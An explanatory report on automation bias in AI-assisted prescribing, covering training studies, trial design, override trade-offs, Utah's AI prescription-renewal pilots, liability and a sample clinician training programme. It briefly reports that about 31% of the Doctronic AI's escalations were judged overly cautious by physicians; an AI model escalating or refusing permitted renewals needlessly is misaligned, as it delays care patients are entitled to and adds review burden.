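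The benefit of practice is harder to transfer to doctors. The students had learned the task without the aid, the faults had known causes, and they could check the evidence with a few clicks. A doctor may not know the right dose, may have to leave the screen to find the patient's weight, and may never learn that she was wrong. Experienced prescribers have also seen software fail before. If one bad experience were enough to make doctors careful, most would be careful already, unless they have learned to distrust only the alerts that failed.

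The most important result for trainers is that the effect of training is specific to the type of failure practised. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function of an automated system. For a prescribing tool, that means practice with cases where the tool fails to give a warning as well as cases where it recommends a wrong dose.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a widely quoted review, is more pessimistic, stating that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The spacecraft experiments are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated, since some students still followed wrong advice after experiencing an earlier failure. But the experiments do not support the claim that training makes no difference, and a fall from 20% to 5% would be worthwhile on a ward.

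### Teaching people where a system fails

Practice with failures may make people check everything more carefully, which takes time. Another approach is to teach them which cases the AI handles badly, so that they can concentrate on those. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) does this with worked examples. People solve a small set of cases, see how the AI performs on them and draw lessons about similar cases. The researchers assumed that someone facing a new case will recall the most similar example and rely on the AI only if that was the right choice in the example. From this assumption they derived a near-optimal way of choosing which examples to teach.

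One study tried training with examples on crowd workers, who answered questions that required combining several facts. Performance improved when the workers drew the right lessons from the examples. This is weaker evidence that the training helped, because those workers may have been the more able or attentive ones, who might have done better anyway.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, added plain-language rules to training. Their algorithm searches the data for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. An LLM then describes each group, refining the description by comparing cases inside and outside it. People learn these rules before they begin work. In user studies on recognising objects in images and answering questions, the method could make people and AI together more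 accurate.

At Mrs Hale's hospital, pharmacists might review several thousand past dose recommendations and mark each as right or wrong. The algorithm might then find that prescribers often accept wrong doses for patients over 75 whose last weight is more than a year old. The resulting rule would be to weigh such patients before accepting a dose, and trainers would illustrate it with real orders, including some in which the old weight was still correct.

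Nobody in these studies was prescribing, and the method depends on information that hospitals may lack. Someone has to know which past recommendations were wrong, and the record alone may not show this. The data must also include the date of each weight, or the algorithm cannot group patients by how old the measurement is. Rules can go out of date when the supplier updates the software, and a prescriber who has learned that the system is reliable for younger patients may stop checking its recommendations for them. If a hospital knows a rule this precise, it may do better to have the software prompt for a new weight than to teach the rule. Teaching is more useful for patterns that the software cannot detect, such as a mismatch between a patient's appearance and the chart.

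### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial would randomly assign prescribers to one of three courses of the same length. One group would attend lectures and discussions on AI literacy. Another would practise on simulated orders, some with planted errors, and receive feedback after each. The third would study something unrelated, such as infection control, and take the better AI course after the trial. The third group needs a course because people may try harder on a test after being trained in anything.

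Everyone would then treat the same simulated patients with help from the same prescribing software. Of its 30 recommendations, 24 might be right and six wrong. The first several should be right, as in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Sánchez notes that ten correct suggestions there established the system's credibility before any wrong ones appeared. One error in five is far more than most prescribers meet at work, so researchers could use the results to compare the courses, but not to predict how many errors doctors would catch on a ward. Participants should also treat a few patients without AI, so that the researchers can tell whether participants got better at checking the AI or learned more pharmacology. The simulation must let doctors ask for a patient to be weighed again without prompting them to do so.

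#### Errors that nobody has practised

Half of the wrong recommendations should be of a kind that the participant has not practised, or the trial will test only whether people remember the exercise. If the researchers held back the same kinds of error from everyone, participants might miss those more often only because they are harder to spot. The researchers can avoid this by dividing the practice group in two and having each half practise the kinds of error held back from the other.

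| Planted error | First half of practice group | Second half of practice group |
|---|---|---|
| Dose based on an outdated weight | Practised | New in the test |
| Correct dose for a different illness | Practised | New in the test |
| Missing warning about a drug bought without prescription | New in the test | Practised |
| Advice from an outdated guideline | New in the test | Practised |

Each kind of error is then familiar to half of the group and new to the other half, so the researchers can compare how well clinicians catch the same error with and without practice on it.

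#### What to count

The main result should combine the wrong recommendations that prescribers override with the right ones that they override needlessly:

Discrimination = share of wrong recommendations overridden − share of right recommendations overridden

Suppose a course raises the share of wrong recommendations that doctors override from 50% to 70%, but also raises the share of right ones they override from 10% to 30%. Discrimination, the gap between the two shares, stays at 40 points, so the course has made doctors more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. The intensive-care physicians who stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones scored 54 points on the same measure.

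The researchers should count a wrong recommendation as caught only if the final order is safe, because a doctor can reject the software's dose and still choose an unsafe one. They should publish both shares and the difference between them, weight errors by the harm they could do, and record the time spent on each patient. Assessors who don't know which course a participant took should judge the orders.

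Clinicians should take the test within a week of the course and again after about six months, with new patients. The registry entry for the 44-physician trial lists a single assessment within four days of enrolment, and the spacecraft experiments tested people on the day they encountered the failure. Neither can show what doctors will remember months after a course.

#### How many prescribers it would take

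Such a trial would have to be larger than the existing ones. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) gives a recruitment target of 25 physicians per group for the 44-physician trial, enough to detect an 8-point difference in scores between sound and flawed advice. Detecting a difference between courses takes more people, because only responses to wrong recommendations show whether someone catches errors.

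Suppose that untrained prescribers override half of the wrong recommendations and a useful course would raise this to 65%. If each person sees six wrong recommendations and decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the trial would need about 56 prescribers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting a further rise from 65% with lectures to 75% with practice would take about 109 in each group. The three groups would then total about 327 people, plus extra to allow for those who miss the retest, which is large for a medical education trial but small for a drug trial.

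#### What each result would mean

If the practice group did better than the lecture group even on unfamiliar errors, hospitals would have good reason to replace lectures with simulation. If it did better only on the errors it had practised, hospitals would need to find out how their own software fails and build exercises around those failures. If the benefit had faded by six months, they would need short, repeated sessions. If neither course improved discrimination more than the infection control training did, the money would be better spent on changing the software.

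A hospital that cannot train all its prescribers at once could run a simpler version by drawing lots to decide who trains first and testing both groups before the second one starts. For the delayed retest, the second group would have to wait six months for its training. That would be a real drawback if the course works, but the hospital cannot know whether it does until someone runs the comparison.

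## When overriding helps patients and when it harms them

Doctors who learn to distrust AI may catch more of its errors, but they may also reject advice that would have helped their patients. Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, argue that research on automation bias does not justify uniform scepticism. They think a clinician should defer to the AI, scrutinise its advice or work through the problem with it, depending on how well she and the AI each perform the task. They also claim that wrong advice from a colleague misleads doctors in the same way as wrong advice from an AI.

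Doctors already adjust how much they rely on each colleague. Mrs Hale's doctor might accept a kidney specialist's advice on a dose, but look up the dose if a new resident suggested it. She can do this because she knows something about each colleague's record, and she needs the same knowledge of software. It is less certain that human and AI advice mislead doctors equally, and the experiments by Vinas and colleagues did not compare the two. Faulty software can also propose the wrong dose of apixaban to every prescriber in the hospital, whereas a colleague who forgets when to reduce it endangers only his own patients.

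### Matching reliance to measured performance

To follow this advice, a hospital has to know how often its prescribers and its software are each right when working alone, and for which patients each makes mistakes. Suppose pharmacists at Mrs Hale's hospital re-examine 200 apixaban decisions and get these invented results.

| Patient's last recorded weight | Software right | Prescribers right without it | Sensible approach |
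|---|---|---|---|
| Taken this month | 99 of 100 | 90 of 100 | Accept the dose unless something contradicts it |
| More than a year old | 80 of 100 | 92 of 100 | Weigh the patient before considering the dose |

Overall, the software and the prescribers are right about equally often (179 and 182 times), but the breakdown shows that the choice between them matters a great deal. Prescribers can use the date of the weight to decide which approach to take.

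Combining a doctor's judgement with the software's recommendations is most useful when they make different mistakes. For example, the software applies cut-offs consistently, while the doctor can ask a patient what she takes for her knee pain. If both tend to go wrong on the same patients, combining them adds little.

### The cost of rejecting right advice

In the simulated sepsis ward round, physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. If clinicians stopped recommendations at the same rates, and 100 out of 1,000 were unsafe, they would stop 83 unsafe ones and 261 safe ones. About three-quarters of their overrides would be mistakes.

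Those mistakes may still be worth making if wrong recommendations are dangerous enough. Compared with following every recommendation, the overrides help patients on balance only if:

83 × harm from following a wrong recommendation > 261 × harm from rejecting a right one

The break-even ratio is 261 divided by 83, or about 3.1. For overriding to help patients overall, following a wrong recommendation must do more than about 3.1 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The table shows how this ratio changes with the AI's accuracy.

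| Share of recommendations that are right | Wrong ones stopped, per 1,000 | Right ones stopped, per 1,000 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds, as in the simulation | 277 | 193 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 166 | 232 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 83 | 261 | 3.1 |
| 95% | 42 | 276 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 8 | 287 | 35 |

The habits that protected patients in the simulation could harm them if the AI were right 99% of the time. A ratio of 35 is easy to exceed when the AI recommends penicillin for a patient with a severe allergy and another antibiotic works nearly as well, but hard to exceed when it recommends a slightly worse blood pressure tablet.

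The table keeps the two stopping rates fixed, but clinicians who rarely see an error would probably stop fewer recommendations of both kinds. The table also leaves out the time clinicians spend checking.

The calculation also assumes that every patient whose doctor rejects a right recommendation is worse off, but often the doctor will choose something equally good. In sepsis, nobody knows the exact best dose, so rejecting a safe dose may often have done the patient no harm. If two-thirds of the 261 patients received an equally good alternative, only 87 would be worse off, and the break-even ratio would fall from 3.1 to about 1. But stopping a wrong recommendation helps only if a better treatment replaces it. If a third of the 83 patients received something just as harmful, about 55 would benefit and the ratio would instead rise to 4.7.

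Apixaban dosing allows fewer equally good choices. If Mrs Hale's doctor, shaken by the error, began halving the dose for every patient over 80, some would get too little. A man of 82 who weighs 80 kg and has a normal creatinine should take 5 mg, and the lower dose would protect him less well against stroke.

A quick check, such as weighing the patient, can do more good than general suspicion because it reduces needless overrides. If weighing patients let prescribers catch the same 83% of wrong recommendations while rejecting only 10% of right ones, then with an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would reject 90 right recommendations per 1,000 instead of 261. The break-even ratio would be 1.1, since they would reject 90 right recommendations for every 83 wrong ones they caught.

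### Clinicians with AI compared with AI alone

A clinician can catch most of an AI's errors and still lower the overall number of correct decisions. In the earlier example, 900 of the AI's 1,000 recommendations are right. Suppose that when clinicians reject a right recommendation, they choose an equally good treatment 80% of the time, and when they reject a wrong one, they find the right treatment half the time. They introduce about 52 errors and correct about 42, which leaves about 890 right decisions, compared with 900 for the AI alone. Patients might still be better off if the corrected errors were more dangerous than the introduced ones.

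In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier analysis of 52 studies. It found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI seldom did better than both the clinician and the AI alone. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a Hindustan Times opinion piece by the physician Rajiva Gupta, gives figures from apparently the same analysis. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician and the AI alone, and some did worse.

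The closest comparison for treatment is a 2025 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians answered open-ended questions about managing patients. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Clinicians in the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues did not outperform the AI alone either.

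Newer systems may widen the gap. Gupta describes a 2026 study in which MIRA, an autonomous system working with simulated patient records, reached the correct diagnosis in 87.8% of 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians. But better diagnoses don't always lead to better outcomes, and he also mentions a Kenyan trial in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

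Only 26 of the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed concerned treatment. Of these, 23 reported benefits and three had neutral or mixed results. But Strong and colleagues counted any favourable result on a study's own measures as a benefit, including whether users liked the system, and only four of the 26 studies measured patient outcomes. The evidence therefore gives hospitals little reason either to assume that a doctor's review always improves on the AI's prescribing or to remove the doctor.

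### Losing trust after a visible error

Doctors may also stop using a good system because they saw it fail once. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In a 2015 study of non-medical forecasting tasks, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm make errors became less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human. In the spacecraft experiments with engineering students, trust fell after an early failure but recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses.

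Little is known about how long such a loss of trust lasts among prescribers. Strong and colleagues found that 57 of the 140 studies explicitly measured trust, and 41 of those relied mainly on self-reports rather than behaviour.

A single error is poor evidence about a system's accuracy. A dose calculator that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one error in its first 20 recommendations, so a prescriber who abandons it after the first error will probably do so within 20 patients. If she is right 85% of the time without it, she will then make about ten more errors per 100 patients than if she had kept following it.

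One error can reveal a fault that will recur. When Mrs Hale's doctor discovers that the software used a weight recorded two years earlier, the doctor has good reason to check the weight in every later case. The discovery gives no new reason to doubt the software's arithmetic when a nurse has weighed the patient that morning.

### Prescribing without review of every case

Some developers go further and argue that some prescribing doesn't need a human to review each case. One form of this already exists. Gupta notes that in 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, software that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Clinicians set the targets and limits rather than approving each dose, and the software can withhold advice or direct a patient to seek help.

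Since around the start of 2026, Utah has been testing a less restricted arrangement with Doctronic, a company whose AI chatbot renews prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules to let companies try out AI products. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term and requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the AI.

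The AI can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists high blood pressure, diabetes and depression among the conditions these drugs treat. The AI cannot renew controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics or, according to the state, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It is also not allowed to start a drug or change a dose.

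The patient confirms her identity online and answers questions about her medicines and health, while the system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the AI must ask about side effects, allergies, interactions and whether the drug is still working. The AI must pass the case to a physician if the answers conflict, the case is complex or the request falls outside its guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

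The department describes three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after it goes to the pharmacy, and in the third, clinicians check only a random sample. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, reports that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug and then a random 10%.

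Those numbers are too small to rule out rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78% chance of finding none in the first 250. The next 10,000 renewals would include about ten dangerous ones, and a 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time.

#### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began. So nobody has yet shown that the AI can renew prescriptions safely without a physician's approval. The available results cover the first five months.

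The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests. Physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

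Of every 1,000 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician questioned about 90. The second physician apparently cleared about 60 of these and left 30 in doubt. If the second physician was always right, the first made two needless queries for each useful one. The reviews then did more good than harm if an unsuitable renewal was more than twice as harmful as a delay to a suitable one. This threshold is much lower than the 35 in the table, partly because a request for laboratory results delays a prescription without rejecting it.

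However, the 97% probably overstates how well the AI performed, because only the cases that the first physician questioned received a second opinion. A second physician would have questioned some of the other 91% too. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something, both physicians could wrongly agree with it. Fierce Healthcare also reports that the state has begun an independent review.

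An earlier claim by the company is even less informative. Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans 99.2% of the time. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the figure came from 500 urgent care cases the company had reviewed itself. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz nevertheless called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

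The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months into the pilot, states that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

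#### Physicians' objections and the state's replies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the program. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because the patient may need a different dose, have developed side effects or have started a drug that interacts with the one being refilled. Without that check, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

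The Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. It said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and it invited the board to review the data and future proposals. This response addresses the board's objection only for phase one, but the objection applies mainly to the later phases, when a prescription could reach the pharmacy before any clinician had seen it.

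Other physicians objected to the loss of oversight. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Nolan that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Michelle Mello of Stanford raised a different problem in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to Stanford Law School's summary, physicians use the end of a prescription to bring patients in for a check-up, and automatic renewal could remove that contact.

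In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller reply, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), to critics who had complained that the AI could renew prescriptions without access to the patient's full medical record. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her kidney function, blood pressure or hospital letters. The office argued that ordinary renewals often rely on no more information than this. Covering doctors approve refills from long queues with little individual review, and in most states pharmacists can issue some emergency refills based on the dispensing history. The office acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person and missing records matter most in long-term illness.

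The memorandum also covers the harm of leaving patients without their drugs, citing an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. An AI that renews a drug in minutes could help some of those patients. But to credit the pilot with this benefit, the state would have to show that the pilot's users would otherwise have gone without their drugs.

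As a compromise, the office requires Doctronic to encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free telehealth appointment, but patients may decline both. The office reasoned that the list of drugs already excluded those for which records matter most. But the same memorandum proposes extra safeguards for apixaban, including current laboratory results, which suggests that the original list did not exclude enough drugs.

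Those safeguards could miss the dosing error in Mrs Hale's case. Before each refill, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding, planned procedures and recently started drugs such as ibuprofen, and would refer her to a physician if she answered yes to any of them. The first refill would last 30 days, and a physician would have to see her at about 90 days. But the AI would not ask about her weight. If she had no bleeding and had taken ibuprofen for years, it could renew the wrong 5 mg dose until that visit. The ban on changing doses would not protect her, because her existing dose is already wrong.

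By November 2026, the state had kept the program but dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It had also set up a joint working group with the licensing board and approved further pilots. One lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' within about a week, and at least 10% each month after that. The licensing board chose a physician to oversee the reviews.

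A second refill pilot, run by August AI, starts with about 148 drugs. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the pilot ranks drugs by risk and adds clearer liability terms, better links to patient records and outside evaluation. These changes address several of the physicians' complaints about Doctronic.

The state has the strongest case for dropping individual review with the acne treatments, since the most likely harm from a wrong choice is irritated skin. Review matters most for drugs like apixaban, where an old error can continue unnoticed and the first sign may be a serious bleed. For drugs in between, the state could reduce review one class at a time, after outside assessors have compared the AI's decisions with those of physicians who hadn't seen the AI's.

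### How liability and workload affect overrides

A doctor deciding whether to override an AI also has to consider how others would judge the decision if the patient were harmed. Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it. The best direct evidence on treatment comes from a 2021 study of mock jurors by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer. They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Doctors who accepted advice to give standard care reduced their risk of being judged liable, but those who rejected non-standard advice and gave standard care instead got no similar protection.

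In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI had found it. Both results give doctors a reason to follow AI advice, especially when it looks conventional. Neither shows what doctors do in a clinic or what a real court would decide.

For Mrs Hale, that incentive favours the wrong dose. If her doctor approves 5 mg and she bleeds, the doctor can point out that the software recommended the usual dose. If the doctor reduces the dose and Mrs Hale has a stroke, a lawyer may ask why the doctor overrode the software. A record of Mrs Hale's weight that day, together with the conditions on the drug's label, shows that the lower dose was standard for her.

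A company has more reason to escalate doubtful cases if it has to pay for harmful renewals. Doctronic said it had malpractice insurance covering the AI, but its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memorandum proposes removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. In the acne pilot, each prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it, so a clinician might have to answer for a decision she had no chance to override.

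Busy clinicians tend to choose whichever response takes less effort, which for an interruptive alert is usually dismissal. In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. Strong and colleagues also describe studies in which frequent false alarms increased the burden of review.

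Accepting a ready-made order is easier than questioning it. Suppose a physician spends a minute on each of 300 AI renewals a day, which takes five hours. If she questions 9% of them, as the first reviewers did in Utah, and each query takes ten minutes to resolve, she needs another four and a half hours. She can finish on time only by approving more or by reading less. Oskowitz told the Associated Press that he envisions AI letting doctors manage thousands more patients than they do now (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, ABC News, 2026). If a clinic wants those doctors to keep catching errors, it has to allow time for queries when it decides how many renewals each doctor reviews.

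## A worked training programme for clinicians and AI experts

Suppose a hospital with 120 prescribers is about to adopt an AI tool that suggests antibiotics and doses. Jang (2026) reports in *Hallym University Kangnam Sacred Heart Hospital to Use AI* that a South Korean hospital started building such a tool in October 2026 and plans to finish in October 2027, after a pilot. Doctors often have to prescribe antibiotics before the laboratory identifies the microbe. The Korean tool will estimate which microbes are likely and whether they are resistant, then list antibiotics for the attending physician to consider before making the final choice.

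The programme proposed below would prepare the 120 prescribers, and the four AI experts who maintain the tool, for a similar arrangement. No hospital has tested it as a whole, and the hours and case numbers are judgements.

| Part | For whom | Time in the first year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing on the tool | Clinicians | 45 minutes | Judgement; a warning alone seems to do little |
| Practice with planted errors | Clinicians | Three 1-hour sessions | Small studies of similar exercises without AI |
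| Personal feedback | Clinicians | 30 minutes | Small, non-randomised studies of prescribing |
| Test | Clinicians | Two 1-hour sittings | Judgement |
| Practice without AI | Clinicians | During ordinary work | Judgement |
| Refreshers | Clinicians | Two of 30 minutes | Judgement |
| Ward observation, error reviews and a task | AI experts | 25 hours | Judgement |
| Joint override reviews | Both | 45 minutes every two weeks | One health system's experience with alerts |

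### The briefing

Before launch, the hospital runs the tool for two months without showing its recommendations to prescribers. Two infection specialists then judge a sample of the tool's recommendations mixed with doctors' own orders, without knowing which are which.

They have to judge each one on its merits, because agreement with doctors is a poor test of accuracy here, as it was for Watson for Oncology. *Comparison of OneChoice AI-based clinical decision support recommendations with infectious disease specialists* tested an antibiotic tool on bloodstream infections in Peru. The tool's top suggestion matched the physicians' choice in 74.59% of cases, and at least one of its suggestions did in 96.14%. A hospital that counted every mismatch as an error could put the error rate at about 25% or 4%, depending on whether it compared only the top suggestion or all of them.

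The briefing presents the results on a single page. With invented figures, it might contain the following.

- **Intended patients:** adults on general wards who are starting an antibiotic by drip. The tool is not for children, pregnant women or patients on dialysis.
- **Data:** the tool reads weight, creatinine, the allergy field and this hospital's laboratory cultures. It does not read letters, free-text notes or results from other hospitals.
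- **Known failures:** the specialists judged 5 in 100 recommendations wrong, but 20 in 100 when the creatinine result was more than two days old.
- **Unknown:** whether patients do better when doctors use the tool.

The last point applies to such tools generally. *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support*, a review of AI in acute hospitals, found several studies suggesting that AI might help doctors choose antibiotics, but concluded that these studies do not establish a benefit to patients.

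The briefing is short because warnings alone protected people poorly in the spacecraft experiments.

### The override procedure

Any prescriber, whatever her grade, may stop a recommendation herself if she doubts it. She calls the ward pharmacist during the day. At night, or whenever the infection is severe, she calls the infection specialist on duty. If they disagree, the consultant responsible for the patient decides. Nobody delays the first dose in a severe infection to settle a question about later doses.

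She then records a reason from a short list, the fact that supports it, and the new order. An entry might read "old patient data; creatinine 1.6 today, tool used 0.8; interval changed to 24 hours".

The hospital's list of override reasons should leave out any option that means no more than "the doctor decided". *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which shows only that a physician agreed. Of the 13,461 free-text entries, 68% were nonsense such as "CCCC". Five options would be enough: old or missing patient data, an allergy or other contraindication, an earlier culture result or local resistance, a patient the tool is not meant for, and an equally good alternative.

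The record goes automatically to the joint review. If the fault could affect other patients, the prescriber also phones the AI expert on call, who can switch off the affected function the same day. For drugs with a narrow margin of safety, such as gentamicin, the prescriber enters the dates of the patient's weight and creatinine measurements on the form, whether she accepts or overrides the advice.

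### Practice sessions and feedback

Clinicians attend three practice sessions in groups of six. In each session, they work alone through 12 invented patients in the training copy of the hospital's record system, spending about three minutes on each, and then debrief as a group for the rest of the hour. For each patient, the clinician records a decision before seeing the AI tool's recommendation, then enters a final order and rates her confidence in it. Four of the 12 recommendations contain planted errors, but the clinicians don't know how many there are.

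*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, recommends much the same combination, plus a "diagnostic time-out" when the AI's advice conflicts with bedside findings. These are expert recommendations, but there is some evidence that similar exercises help.

*Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* (Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues, 2014) describes an exercise in which doctors training in intensive care had ten minutes to review an invented patient's electronic record containing 14 safety problems, followed immediately by a debrief. Twenty-five doctors repeated the exercise with a different patient at least a week later, most of them after more than four weeks. The share of problems they found rose from about 40% to 63%. 21% of first-time participants noticed that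 an antibiotic dose was wrong for the patient's kidney function, compared with 48% of those who had done the exercise before.

The evaluation had no control group, so some of the improvement could come from the extra weeks at work. Those weeks are unlikely to explain all of it, because the returning doctors, mostly residents, also did better than more senior trainees attempting the exercise for the first time (62% against 49%). Still, about half of the returning doctors failed to notice that the antibiotic dose was wrong.

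*Computer‐based simulation to reduce EHR‐related chemotherapy ordering errors* (Wyatt, Freedman and colleagues, 2020) describes one-hour individual sessions on ordering chemotherapy at the Mayo Clinic, followed by a group session over lunch. Eight clinicians avoided an average of 5.5 of 10 known hazards at first and 7.4 about three months later (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.24 to 3.51). The later session repeated the scenarios, so participants may have remembered the answers.

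The Mayo team used training only for hazards that it could not easily remove by changing the software. The antibiotic programme should follow the same rule.

Feedback may matter as much as practice. In *Improving junior doctor medicine prescribing and patient safety*, Green, Shahzad and colleagues (2020) gave junior doctors in England two days of simulated patient encounters, then counted their real prescribing errors over four months. On the kidney wards, those who also received structured personal feedback on videos of their performance made an average of 6.0 errors each, compared with 14.6 for those who had the simulation alone and 9.6 for junior doctors with no such training.

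Each group had only 7 to 12 doctors, and the researchers did not assign them at random. The counts also don't account for how much each doctor prescribed. They are still a reason to keep the feedback rather than cut it to save money, though they don't prove that simulation without feedback does harm. In the antibiotic programme, each clinician spends 30 minutes with a pharmacist reviewing a recording of the clinician's screen. They also compare how thorough the clinician thought her checking was with how many errors she caught, an exercise that *From authoring to editing* proposes for trainees who review AI-written notes.

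### Two practice cases

#### Wrong advice: Mr Lund

Mr Lund is 76, weighs 72 kg and has a severe kidney infection. The tool proposes the antibiotic cefepime, 2 g every 12 hours, and displays a creatinine clearance of 80 ml per minute. Creatinine clearance estimates how fast the kidneys filter the blood. For men, the usual formula is:

Creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg per decilitre)

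The tool used a creatinine of 0.8 from an admission eight months ago. This morning's result, which arrived after the tool had made its calculation, is 1.6. A letter from Mr Lund's family doctor shows his creatinine was also 1.6 three weeks ago. The correct clearance is therefore 40, and the cefepime label gives 2 g every 24 hours for a clearance between 30 and 60. The proposed order would give him twice as much cefepime as he should have, and too much can cause confusion and seizures.

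The learner should make these checks:

1. Choose an antibiotic and dose before looking at the tool's advice.
2. Find the date of the creatinine result and look for a newer one.
3. Recalculate the clearance and compare it with the label.
4. Find out whether his kidney function is stable. The letter shows that it is.
5. Give the first 2 g at once, because it is the same in both schedules, and change the interval before the second dose is due.
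6. Record the override and report the old result.

In the debrief, the teacher asks those who caught the error what made them look, and asks the others to go back through what they opened. Some may have seen the old result without noticing its date. A learner who noticed the problem but withheld all treatment while she investigated has also made a mistake.

The teacher then changes one fact. If Mr Lund's creatinine had risen from 0.8 to 1.6 overnight, the formula would be unreliable. A specialist might then keep the full dose for a day or two to avoid undertreating a severe infection, which could itself be harming his kidneys. In that case the right response is to call the specialist.

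#### Right advice that looks odd: Mrs Brandt

Mrs Brandt is 58 and critically ill with a bloodstream infection caused by MRSA, a bacterium resistant to many antibiotics. A nurse weighed her this morning at 80 kg. Her kidneys have worked poorly for years, with a stable clearance of 25. The tool proposes a first dose of 2 g of vancomycin and no second dose until the laboratory has measured the vancomycin level in her blood.

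Many learners will want to halve this dose, especially after treating Mr Lund. Vancomycin can damage the kidneys, and 2 g looks like a lot for someone whose kidneys are already weak. But the recommendation is right. The first dose has to bring the drug up to a useful concentration throughout the body, and the amount needed depends mainly on her size:

Starting concentration ≈ dose ÷ (0.7 litres per kg × weight)

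For Mrs Brandt, a 2 g dose gives about 36 mg per litre and a 1 g dose only about 18. Weak kidneys slow the fall in concentration afterwards, so they affect later doses. American consensus guidance from 2020 recommends a first dose of 20 to 35 mg per kg for critically ill adults, and 2 g gives her 25 mg per kg.

The learner should confirm that the weight is recent, work out the dose per kilogram, compare it with the guidance and check for an allergy. She should also check that the order is for a single dose and that someone has arranged the blood test. Then she should keep the recommendation. A quick call to the pharmacist is also a good outcome, provided it doesn't delay treatment.

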